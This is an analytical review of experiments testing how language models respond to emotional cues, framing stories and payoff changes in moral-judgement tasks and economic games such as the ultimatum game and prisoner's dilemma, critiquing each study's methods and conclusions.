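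Liu and colleagues tested two models that answer directly, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Their main experiment had 1,017 human participants, and follow-ups brought the total to 1,159. They created four agents for each person in the main experiment, 4,068 in all, by giving each model a description of that person that included age, gender and questionnaire scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. People and agents rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt about the split, and how intensely, before and after choosing.

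The percentages below are punishment rates. Each is a sum of coefficients from the researchers' regression, which has a separate term for every combination of group, split and cost.

| | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, costs 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
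| **o3-mini** | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 13% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini went from almost never punishing to almost always punishing when a single point moved from Player 2 to Player 1. People's punishment rate roughly doubled at that step, but it kept rising as the splits became more unequal. When punishment was free, the models already punished slightly unfair splits so often that their rate could barely rise for very unfair ones.

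The models responded quite differently to cost. DeepSeek-V3 barely responded, and GPT-3.5 responded backwards, punishing a 16:14 split more often when doing so cost nearly everything it had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were less sensitive to cost than people, and that conclusion fits three of the four models well.

This account fits o3-mini less well. For a 16:14 split, raising the cost of punishment from 0 to 9 points cut o3-mini's punishment rate by 64 percentage points, about twice the fall among people. For a 20:10 split, the rate fell by only 18 percentage points, against 52 for people. When punishment cost 9 points, o3-mini punished 35% of 16:14 splits, 63% of 17:13 splits and 82% of 20:10 splits. It would pay more to punish more unfair splits, as an observer weighing fairness against cost would. It differed from people mainly in how much it would pay.

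Some of that gradual rise could come from averaging over agents with different personas, each following a cruder rule. But it can't all come from agents that ignore cost. Each agent saw the 16:14 split at both prices, so a fall of 64 points means at least 64% of them punished when punishing was free and accepted the split when punishing was expensive.

### What the shares of the decision mean

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict each group's choices from four factors: the split, the cost, and the two ratings of feeling made before the choice. They then divided the credit for its predictions among the four:

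| | Split | Cost | How pleasant the feeling was | How intense it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 34% | 31% | 21% | 14% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 54% | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 37% | 11% | 32% | 20% |
| **o3-mini** | 9% | 27% | 43% | 22% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 16% | 21% | 41% | 22% |

Cost made up a smaller share in every model than in people, and the two ratings of feeling made up over 60% in the reasoning models. These figures are the main support for the claim that models put emotion ahead of cost.

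These percentages measure how useful each factor was for predicting choices, which can differ from how much weight the chooser gave it. GPT-3.5's 28% for cost is close to the human figure, but GPT-3.5 responded to cost in the wrong direction. The 9% for the split in o3-mini is also misleading. Unequal splits made o3-mini report unpleasant feelings, so its emotion ratings already contained most of the information about the split, and the program could use those ratings instead. If o3-mini had simply judged the split unfair and expressed that judgement as a displeasure rating, its effect would have been counted as emotion.

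The low share for cost in o3-mini also depended on the personas it was asked to play. When the researchers removed the descriptions of people and reran the models, the share rose from 27% to 44% in o3-mini, well above the human figure, and from 21% to 27% in DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek-V3 it stayed low, at 9%. Liu and colleagues kept the personas because they made the models' overall pattern of feelings and choices more like people's.

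### Did the emotion cause the punishment?

When splits were unequal, o3-mini was more likely to punish the more unpleasant it rated its feelings. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73, compared with −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.19 for people. A model could produce this correlation without using emotion if judging the split unfair led separately to a negative rating and a decision to punish.

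Liu and colleagues therefore ran the agents through the same 60 rounds without asking about feelings. The agents' choices changed a great deal, which suggests that the ratings did not merely describe decisions the models would have made anyway. The researchers estimate that asking about feelings roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and for o3-mini, which would raise a 50% chance of punishing to 67%. It multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. It also made the models' choices less sensitive to cost.

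The human result comes from 76 people, who first made five choices without the question and then ten with it. A comparison group of 66 solved simple sums instead and entered their answers on the same kind of grid. Their punishment rate did not change, so the effect in people doesn't come from practice or filling in a grid. But the people in this follow-up saw much harsher splits than the models did, with Player 2 getting between 10% and 23% of the money, so it is risky to compare the size of the effect in people and models.

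The maths task was also given only to people, so the models' results don't show whether the effect came from emotion or from being asked an extra question. Asking "how do you feel about this split?" draws attention to the split and suggests that feelings about it are relevant. A question such as "how unequal is this split?" might have raised punishment just as much.

The sample answer in the models' prompt adds to this worry. It illustrated the required format with an unpleasant feeling, a decision to punish, and then a pleasant feeling. A model that copied this pattern would show both links that Liu and colleagues found, from bad feelings to punishment and from punishment to feeling better. The version without the emotion question also had a sample answer that chose punishment, but it didn't connect punishment with emotion.

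People also first rated their feelings before they learned the cost of punishment, whereas the models received the split and the cost together. The models' ratings of the split could therefore also have been reactions to the cost. DeepSeek-V3 shows some sign of this, as its ratings of unequal splits became more negative as the cost rose. People's ratings hardly changed with cost, as one would expect, since they had not yet seen it.

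### A fairness rule would ignore cost too

Someone who punished all unfairness on principle would also ignore the cost of doing so, even without emotion. DeepSeek-V3 behaved almost exactly this way. Punishing every unequal split and accepting every equal one would mean punishing in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%, and DeepSeek-V3 punished in 82%.

The models' instructions practically included such a rule. According to them, giving Player 2 exactly 15 might indicate a fair division, and other divisions were not absolutely fair. A model that took this literally would change its behaviour between 15:15 and 16:14, which is where the jump occurred. Liu and colleagues say that people received equivalent instructions, but people did not respond so sharply. People and models therefore still differ, but the difference could be in how literally they take instructions.

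However, a fixed rule doesn't easily explain why the emotion question mattered so much, because someone with a firm principle about fairness should apply it whether or not anyone asks how they feel. The most plausible account for DeepSeek-V3 is that the emotion question makes the model more likely to apply a rule that ignores cost. Researchers could test this by keeping the split at 16:14 and saying that Player 1 did more of the work. A model following a rule about unequal numbers would still punish, while a model responding to unfairness should stop, whether or not emotion is involved.

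The reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two models, yet their emotion ratings mattered more as punishment became more expensive. Liu and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of an unfair split passed through the emotion rating. Between low and high cost, this indirect effect tripled for o3-mini, from 0.039 to 0.117 on their scale, and rose from 0.006 to 0.029 for DeepSeek-R1. Among people it fell from 0.036 to 0.020. The researchers interpret this as a sign that emotion pushes reasoning models towards punishment when cost should deter them.

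At least part of the reversal may simply reflect how much o3-mini's and people's choices varied at each price. When punishment was free, o3-mini punished about 99% of unequal splits, which left almost no variation for its ratings to predict. Its choices varied only when punishment was expensive, so its ratings could predict them only then. People's choices varied a lot when punishment was cheap, but at the highest price they rarely punished the less unequal splits.

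DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also used relatively more emotion words than people's explanations did, and relatively fewer words about fairness. The difference was small, and stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a decision.

### How far the punishment results reach

The study's 4,068 agents are four models, each sampled 1,017 times with different descriptions, so the study is narrower than the number of agents makes it look. The large sample gives a precise estimate of what these four models do with these prompts, but very little evidence about any other model. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are developing somewhat as children do, from all-or-nothing reactions towards a balance of fairness and cost. Two reasoning models and two others, the newest released in May 2025, are weak support for such a broad claim.

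People also had little at stake. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost them about one US cent. Their strong response to cost may reflect how they treat points in a game more than what they would give up to punish someone in real life. The models had nothing at stake, but that doesn't explain why o3-mini responded strongly to cost and DeepSeek-V3 didn't.

The results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did not weigh cost as people do, and that asking about feelings can make models harsher. They don't establish that anything like outrage was responsible.

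### Adding a feeling to an unchanged act

Saim and Jiang tested this more directly in April 2026 by adding a narrator's emotion to short descriptions of acts. For example, one description is of a person buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. One new version begins "Feeling joy" and the other "Feeling remorse". GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion for each act from a list of twelve and wrote both new versions. Seven models then rated how acceptable all three versions were on a scale from 1 to 7.

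The acts came from two collections. One contains everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The main analysis used 4,678 of these conflicts that divided opinion. The other collection contains 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, arranged in contrast sets of four nearly identical claims. In one set, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The claim is reasonable if it is their anniversary or her birthday, and unreasonable if his brother has just died or she cheated on him.

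Positive emotions raised the average rating of the everyday acts in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. The ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, shifted the most, by +1.21 with positive emotions and −1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted by only +0.12 and −0.24. Ratings tended to shift less in bigger models of the same family. With positive emotions, for instance, the shift was +0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.47 for Llama-3.3-70B.

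Saim and Jiang found that emotion considerably shifted the smaller models' judgments even on acts about which most people agree. Llama-3.1-8B shifted by +1.18 and −0.87 on these acts, more than on the divisive ones. In that model, at least, emotion affected clear cases as well as close ones, where it could reasonably tip the judgment.

### Contrast collapse and contrast flip

A model whose ratings shift may still be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. If joy adds one point to the rating of every claim about dinner, the model still rates the anniversary as a better reason than the cheating. Saim and Jiang therefore measured the gap between the average ratings of the two reasonable claims and the two unreasonable claims in each set.

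Contrast collapse occurs when adding an emotion makes this gap smaller, in either direction. In a contrast flip, the gap changes sign, so the pair of claims with the lower average now has the higher one. In Saim and Jiang's example, the reasonable claims initially average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, a gap of 2.5. After a negative emotion is added, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, a gap of −0.5. The set counts as both a collapse and a flip because the gap is smaller and has changed sign.

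| | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average shift, positive emotion** | +0.90 | +0.22 |
| **Average shift, negative emotion** | −1.09 | −0.29 |
| **Collapse, positive emotion** | 52% | 18% |
| **Collapse, negative emotion** | 40% | 30% |
| **Flip, positive emotion** | 18% | 4% |
| **Flip, negative emotion** | 19% | 3% |

Qwen-3-8B reversed the order in nearly 20% of the sets, and GPT-5.1 in about 3.6%. The highest rate for any model was 20%, for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions.

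The flips are more informative than the collapses, because any reduction in the gap, however small, counts as a collapse. If adding a few words moved the ratings at random, the gap would shrink about as often as it grew, so a collapse rate of 40 or 50% isn't alarming in itself. Saim and Jiang didn't test a neutral addition such as "On a Tuesday", which would have shown how much the ratings move when the added words carry no emotion.

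Such a test would also help interpret the flips, because some sets flip easily. Each average covers only two claims, so changing one rating by one point moves the gap by half a point. If a model barely distinguished the reasonable claims from the unreasonable ones to begin with, a couple of small changes could reverse their order. A high flip rate can therefore mean that emotion has a strong effect, that the model had a weak grasp of the reasons, or both. A flip can also be a correction, if the model started with the wrong order.

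Models whose ratings shift by similar amounts can differ greatly in how often their sets flip. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 0.79, nearly as much as Qwen-3-8B's, but only 3% of its sets flipped. The larger model was far better at keeping the good reasons above the bad ones. The average shift alone would suggest that the two models were about equally vulnerable.

The limits of the rating scale may also explain part of the narrowing. A reasonable claim rated 6 out of 7 has little room to rise, while an unreasonable one rated 2 has plenty. Positive emotions did raise the ratings of unreasonable claims more than those of reasonable ones, and negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more. A model that reacted to the emotion in the same way every time would produce this pattern, because ratings can't go past either end of the scale.

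The prompt also made a reaction more likely. It asked the models to compare each emotional version with the original and consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability of the act, which a model could take to mean that the emotions should matter. The results show that models can change their verdicts because of a feeling when a prompt points to it, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a user mentions a feeling in passing.

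### Is remorse an irrelevant cue?

Remorse tended to raise the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and relief and pride sometimes lowered them even though they are positive. A model that only counted pleasant feelings as good and unpleasant ones as bad would not do this, so at least some of the models were responding to the particular emotion.

Whether models should respond to remorse depends on what they are judging. If they are judging only the act, remorse looks irrelevant, because buying the puppy has the same consequences for the dogs in the shelter whatever the buyer feels. But remorse is evidence about the buyer, who recognises a reason against the purchase and may be less likely to do it again. People often forgive those who show remorse, and a rater could easily let a better opinion of the person affect the rating of the act.

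All four of the people who rated the acts for Saim and Jiang also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, so if human judgement is the standard, the models' reaction to remorse isn't necessarily a fault. That reaction is harder to defend when the models rate claims about what someone deserves. Remorse might make a woman who cheated more sympathetic, for example, but it hardly entitles her to a dinner. GPT-OSS-20B raised its ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.70 points when the speaker felt remorse.

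Other emotions can change what a reader believes about the act itself. Saim and Jiang added emotions in four ways, including "Feeling fear", "Out of fear" and an adverb such as "angrily". "Out of" gives a motive. A parent who cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet out of fear probably knows of some danger, while one who does it out of anger may be taking revenge. Many people think motives matter morally, so a model that rates these two cases differently may be doing so for a good reason. The adverb describes how the person acted, which can also matter. "Feeling joy" comes closest to a pure emotional cue, but the published averages combine all four forms.

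Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a fact that cancels what the emotion suggests. Suppose the puppy buyer feels remorse but would do the same again. If remorse raised the rating because it suggested better behaviour in future, its effect should shrink here. Similarly, a parent might act out of fear after reading a story that turned out to be false. A model that still gave "remorse" or "fear" the same weight would be responding to the word rather than to what the emotion suggests.

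GPT-5.1's average shift for negative emotions was small partly because its reactions to different emotions cancelled out. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse, the average nearly doubled, from −0.24 to −0.47. GPT-5.1 still shifted much less than Qwen-3-8B, which averaged −1.46 without remorse.

### Do people react less?

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the shifts they found in models. Their evidence is a random sample of 100 everyday acts, each of which four annotators rated in all three versions. The table shows how far each annotator's average rating moved from the original when the narrator felt something:

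| Annotator | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| **Second** | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| **Third** | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| **Fourth** | +0.08 | +0.85 |

On average, positive emotions raised the ratings by 0.20 and negative emotions raised them by 0.25. Only the first annotator's ratings rose with positive emotions and fell with negative ones, as most of the models' ratings did.

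Four annotators are too few to show much about people in general. If they were a random sample of raters, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −0.5 to +1.0 for a negative emotion and from about −0.2 to +0.6 for a positive one. Both of Qwen-3-8B's shifts fall well outside these ranges, so it probably reacts more strongly than people. Both of GPT-5.1's shifts fall inside them, and the annotators responded slightly more to positive emotions than GPT-5.1 did.

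Individual annotators also reacted to the emotions, even though their average reaction was small. With anger, one annotator lowered the ratings by 1.1 points on average, while another raised them by 0.6. These reactions partly cancel in the average, just as GPT-5.1's reactions to remorse and anger do. People may differ from the smaller models more in how much they disagree about whether to raise or lower the ratings than in how strongly they react.

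The theory behind the experiment doesn't clearly predict how people will respond either. Affect-as-information theory is about the feelings of the person making the judgement, but in this experiment the feelings belonged to the narrator, and reading that a stranger felt joy while buying a puppy need not make the reader joyful. An annotator who treated the emotion as information about the narrator would be doing something different from what the theory describes, and possibly more sensible.

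*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, a 2025 paper by Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, tested models on posts from the same Reddit forum. According to Saim and Jiang, who cite the paper, the models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on to decide who was in the wrong. If so, models are too insensitive to emotion, whereas the newer experiment suggests that several of them are too sensitive.

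Both results could be true if models react mainly to emotions that the text names. "Feeling anger" at the start of a single sentence is hard to miss, particularly when the prompt asks about it. In a long post, a reader may have to infer from a curt reply or an unreturned phone call that somebody was hurt. A model could therefore overreact to a named emotion and still miss an implied one. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the two results, but researchers could test it by presenting the same emotion once by name and once through the person's actions. People who understand the emotion in both versions should respond similarly to each, while a model relying on the word would respond only to the first.

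## Do models respond to the wording of a game or to its payoffs?

The story around a game can act as a cue, much as an emotional word can. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, tested this by combining four games with five stories. The study, first posted in 2023, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The stories were about national leaders at a summit, chief executives in a business meeting, industry leaders negotiating environmental commitments, colleagues competing for a promotion, and friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

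In all four games, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The games differ in which choice earns a player more:

| | If the other cooperates, it pays to | If the other defects, it pays to | GPT-4 usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Defect | Defect | Defected |
| **Snowdrift (or Chicken)** | Defect | Cooperate | Defected |
| **Stag hunt** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperated |
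| **Prisoner's delight** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperated |

GPT-4's choices match the first column exactly and don't follow the second. It may have chosen the best response to a cooperating player, or it may just have chosen the action with the biggest number. The highest payoff was always 10, and a player could get it only by defecting in the first two games and only by cooperating in the last two. So GPT-4 did respond to payoffs, but a very simple rule could explain its choices.

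GPT-3.5 rarely cooperated, and whether it did depended much more on the story than on the game. LLaMA-2 responded to both. In three of the five stories, it played all four games differently, cooperating most in the prisoner's delight and least in the prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the story about friends influenced it more than any other story or game did. All three models cooperated more when given that story.

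These results show that three models given the same prompts could rely on different parts of them. The results depend on the stories and payoffs tested, so GPT-4 may not put payoffs first in general.

### Payoffs told as a story

Lorè and Heydari gave the models the payoffs as numbers, which makes it obvious that the task is a game. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, wanted something closer to ordinary life, so they had Llama 3.3 70B write stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but without the numbers. It wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations of topic (ten in all), setting (real or imaginary) and relationship between the players (allies, enemies or neutral). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose what to do.

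GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time, while Llama did so 54% and 40% of the time. The topic also mattered, with Llama cooperating in 75% of the stories about twenty-first-century global politics but only 26% of those about sport. In one of the stranger results, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of the stories about allies in fifth-century politics when the setting was real and 37% when it was imaginary. The choices varied just as much when the models' responses explicitly identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

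The models may not always have been playing the same game. In one of the published stories, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between offering strict and flexible loans. If both choose strict loans, they have moderate success in promoting economic stability. If only the World Bank switches to flexible loans, it gets a short-term boost to its reputation. A prisoner's dilemma requires that boost to be worth more than the shared success, and many readers would think it was worth less. Cooperating would be a reasonable choice for a model that ranked the outcomes that way, so differences in behavior between topics could partly come from differences in payoffs.

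Robinson and Burden also showed the models each story twice, with the cooperative option labelled A and then B. This changed the choice in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. But in the great majority of contexts the models cooperated less when the cooperative option came second, and chance alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

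*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of stories and numerical payoffs, using newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its 1,535 scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas about high-stakes uses of AI. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them faster, while a rival country makes the same choice. Each model played against itself. When the models were given only the story, both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, averaged over 15 models.

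The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the models reached the highest combined payoff 10.6 percentage points less often and a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, which in a prisoner's dilemma means both defect. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

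Removing the story has a bigger effect than adding numbers, but it is a weaker test of wording. An arms race endangers people who are not players, and removing the story removes them too. A model that had been weighing their interests should then cooperate less. Adding numbers keeps those people in the scenario, so a change in behavior is more likely to come from the presentation. Even so, a model could reasonably treat the numbers as final values that already include the moral costs.

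The effect of adding numbers also varied by model. Most of it came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, which reached the best joint outcome 15 to 30 points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached that outcome more often.

### When the story adds a moral cost

Some of the stories used to frame a game are meant to change what is at stake. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, each in a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, competing firms can make a household cleaning product safely, or more cheaply in a way that harms the environment. The third is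 about two AI companies and their users' privacy. The other player was scripted either to always cooperate or to always defect.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions than in the neutral version. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34% to 56%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 1% to 15%. Qwen3 235B never cooperated in the neutral version and cooperated 8% of the time in the moral ones.

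The privacy game shows why this need not be a response to mere wording. Suppose 100 people sign up for the two companies' products in a month, and each user is worth one unit of profit. The payoffs are then:

| | Other respects privacy | Other violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Respect privacy** | 50, 50 | 25, 75 |
| **Violate privacy** | 75, 25 | 30, 30 |

If the other company respects privacy, violating it moves 25 users from one company to the other and leaves the total at 100. Someone who counted only the companies' profits would respect privacy here only if their w were above 1, meaning they cared more about the competitor's profits than their own. The main reason to cooperate is the harm to users, which the payoffs don't include. A model that ignores this harm to maximise profit is responding to the payoffs, but it is leaving out something that matters to the decision.

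It's hard to tell which parts of the stories the models were responding to. Most models cooperated most in the contract story, where cheating hurts only the business partner, and least in the privacy story, where it hurts outsiders. That would be odd if harm to outsiders were driving their choices. But the contract story also contains a promise, which is a separate moral reason to cooperate, and Backmann and colleagues point out that its players are partners, while those in the other two stories are competitors. Testing a story about competitors with a contract, or partners without one, would separate the effect of the promise from that of the partnership.

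### Telling the model to be selfish

A single line about the player's character can affect a model's choices more than the structure of the game does. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested this in trust games with the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Games lasted one round, six rounds, or up to six rounds with a die that could end the game early. The researchers either told each chatbot to play as a selfish or an unselfish person, or gave it no character.

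In the one-shot game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% of its points when playing a selfish character and 73% when playing an unselfish one. Claude sent 20% and 87%. Across all the games, changing the character had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the chatbot. Changing the type of game had less than a fifth as much effect as changing the character on the amounts sent, and almost no effect on the amounts returned.

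The large effect of the assigned character isn't evidence of a shortcut, because a model told to be selfish is following instructions when it sends less. The weak effect of the game is more interesting, because people treat a repeated game quite differently from a one-shot game. In an earlier experiment used for comparison, 82 women returned 17% in the one-shot game and 34% in the first round of the repeated one. The more selfish participants adjusted to their partners' behavior about as much as the unselfish ones did. With no assigned character, only Claude both sent and returned more in the ordinary repeated game than in the one-shot game, and this did not carry over to the version with the die.

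The method may have made the chatbots look less responsive than they were. The researchers asked each one to play against itself, with 30 one-shot games or 5 repeated games in each request. A chatbot writing both sides of several games in one answer has no real partner to react to. So the study is good evidence that an assigned character changes how much these chatbots give, but weaker evidence that they can't respond to another player.

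### A future with no chance of happening

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) most clearly separates a cue from what it usually stands for. The study gave six models a prisoner's dilemma from an earlier experiment with people. Each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10.

In some sessions the players knew how many rounds they would play, while in others a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would continue. A chance of continuing can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, because defecting now may make the other player less willing to cooperate later. Suppose the other player would respond to one defection by defecting for good, and d is the chance of another round. Cooperating throughout earns 65/(1 − d) on average, and defecting throughout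 earns 100 + 35d/(1 − d). Cooperation does better when d is above about 0.54.

If the chance is zero, there is no future to protect, and the game is the same as one with exactly one round. People treated it that way. These are the percentages of choices that were cooperative:

| | Exactly one round | 0% chance of continuing | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
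| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| **GPT-4o** | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| **o1** | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

On average, the models cooperated 16% of the time in the one-round game and 33% of the time when the chance of continuing was zero. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language about the future may have influenced the models too much. But the two Claude models account for nearly all of the gap, and the average for the other four rose only from 8.6% to 9.4%. Two of those four, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly cooperated in any condition.

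Raising the chance of continuing from 0 to 75% barely changed how often either Claude model cooperated, while people's cooperation quadrupled. Each model made only 32 choices in each one-round condition, but a rise from 12 cooperative choices to 32 is too large to be random variation. The models also played the three versions of the game in sequence, so habits from a longer game might have carried over into the zero-chance game. Such carryover can't fully explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation, because half of its choices came from a session that began with the zero-chance game, and it cooperated every time there too.

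### Do larger stakes change the choice?

Two of the studies above contain some evidence that models respond to what they stand to lose. In some of their games, Backmann and colleagues added a rule eliminating any player whose payoff fell too low, and all nine models cooperated less with this rule. Cobben and colleagues found that models reached the best joint outcome in 77% of Chicken games, where mutual defection is disastrous, compared with 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. But in both cases the text changed along with the stakes, and the alarming words in a rule about survival or a story about disaster may also have affected the models' choices.

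The same problem affects half of an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024). They first tested whether small open models preferred an option worth 20 points to options worth 10 or 5. Only five of the 19 models passed, and the smaller ones tended to be swayed by the options' labels. Some of those that passed then faced two prisoner's dilemmas, one about sharing an air conditioner and one about sharing a life-support system. Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 preferred to cooperate over the air conditioner and leaned towards self-interest over life support. People also cooperate less when the stakes are high, but a model could produce this result by reacting to the words "life support".

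Their second game, the traveler's dilemma, varied only the size of a penalty. An airline has broken two passengers' identical antiques and asks each to claim a value of up to $100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, except that the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. With a penalty of $2, claiming $99 instead of $100 gains a player $1 if the other claims $100, $2 if the other claims $99, and nothing otherwise. With a penalty of $20, the first two gains rise to $19 and $20. Solar and Mistral were indifferent between the two claims when the penalty was $2 and leaned towards $99 when it was $20. Someone weighing the payoffs would do the same, and people also lower their claims when the penalty rises. The result is modest, but emotional wording or a change of story can't explain it.

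Evidence from larger and newer models is mixed. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, April 2026) compared ten models with people from an earlier experiment in India. The models divided sums between 20 and 200,000 rupees, answering each question 150 times. In the ultimatum game the other player can reject the offer, which is an extra reason to be generous, but only five models gave more in it than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

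People in the Indian experiment offered a smaller share as the sum grew, which makes sense because rejecting even 10% of a large sum means giving up a lot of money. Offering a constant share would also be defensible, but most of the models' offers went up and down as the sum increased. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, and they averaged 2%, against 19% for people and 45% for GPT-5.1. The instructions, which the researchers took from the human experiment, included an explanation that a proposer who wants the most money should offer as little as possible. Very low offers may therefore show that a model followed this explanation rather than weighed the chance of rejection.

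Another test is to multiply every payoff by the same number. Like a bigger pot in the dictator game, this should not affect the choices of a player who cares only about the payoffs, even one who gives some weight to the other player's. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. The models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions in different models.

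The game's story is about two suspects under interrogation, and a player might reasonably place a fixed value on not betraying the other. That value would count for less as the penalties grew, so the player would cooperate less, if anything. This reasoning can't explain why some models cooperated more and others less.

The models' responses to an assigned character raise a more basic doubt about whether they understood the payoffs. Han and colleagues told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated *more* as selfish players. One possible explanation is that they mistook the penalties for rewards. Before scaling, the penalties were 6 each if both defected, 2 each if both cooperated, and 0 for a lone defector against 10 for the player who cooperated. If these numbers were rewards, cooperating would be the selfish choice, because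 it would earn 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. The Chinese and Arabic prompts even told the models to maximise a reward, an error that the researchers kept from earlier materials. Misreading wouldn't by itself explain why Claude and Gemini behaved as expected when the penalties were larger. Still, a model that mistook penalties for rewards could appear insensitive to the payoffs even if it responded strongly to them.

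### Is the wording a cue or a piece of information?

A good reply to much of this evidence is that a story includes information that a table of payoffs leaves out. Friends usually meet again, talk to each other and remember being cheated, so a player who defects against a friend in a one-off game may do better in the game but lose the friendship. Lorè and Heydari got an explanation of this kind when they asked GPT-4 why it cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma. Its answer gave the fact that the game would happen only once as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no later chance to adjust. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but this one makes sense if the friendship continues after the game.

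People respond to such stories too, so it would be unfair to hold models to a stricter standard. In one line of research, people played differently depending on whether experimenters presented the game as a Wall Street venture or a community effort (cited in Lorè and Heydari; Robinson and Burden). Robinson and Burden also cite a 2020 study by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, which found framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. This fits the idea that people use the framing to guess what the other player will do, since the other player in a dictator game makes no decision.

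Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for two of their set-ups three times each without changing the meaning, and GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's cooperation rates changed by only about 2 percentage points on average. Changing who the players were or what they had promised had a far larger effect.

Describing a game in terms of friends, allies or a moral story changes what a sensible player would believe or care about, so experiments that do this can't show that a model was following a shortcut. The change explains the effects of those descriptions quite well. It also explains at least some of the difference between a full story and a bare payoff table in Cobben and colleagues' experiment.

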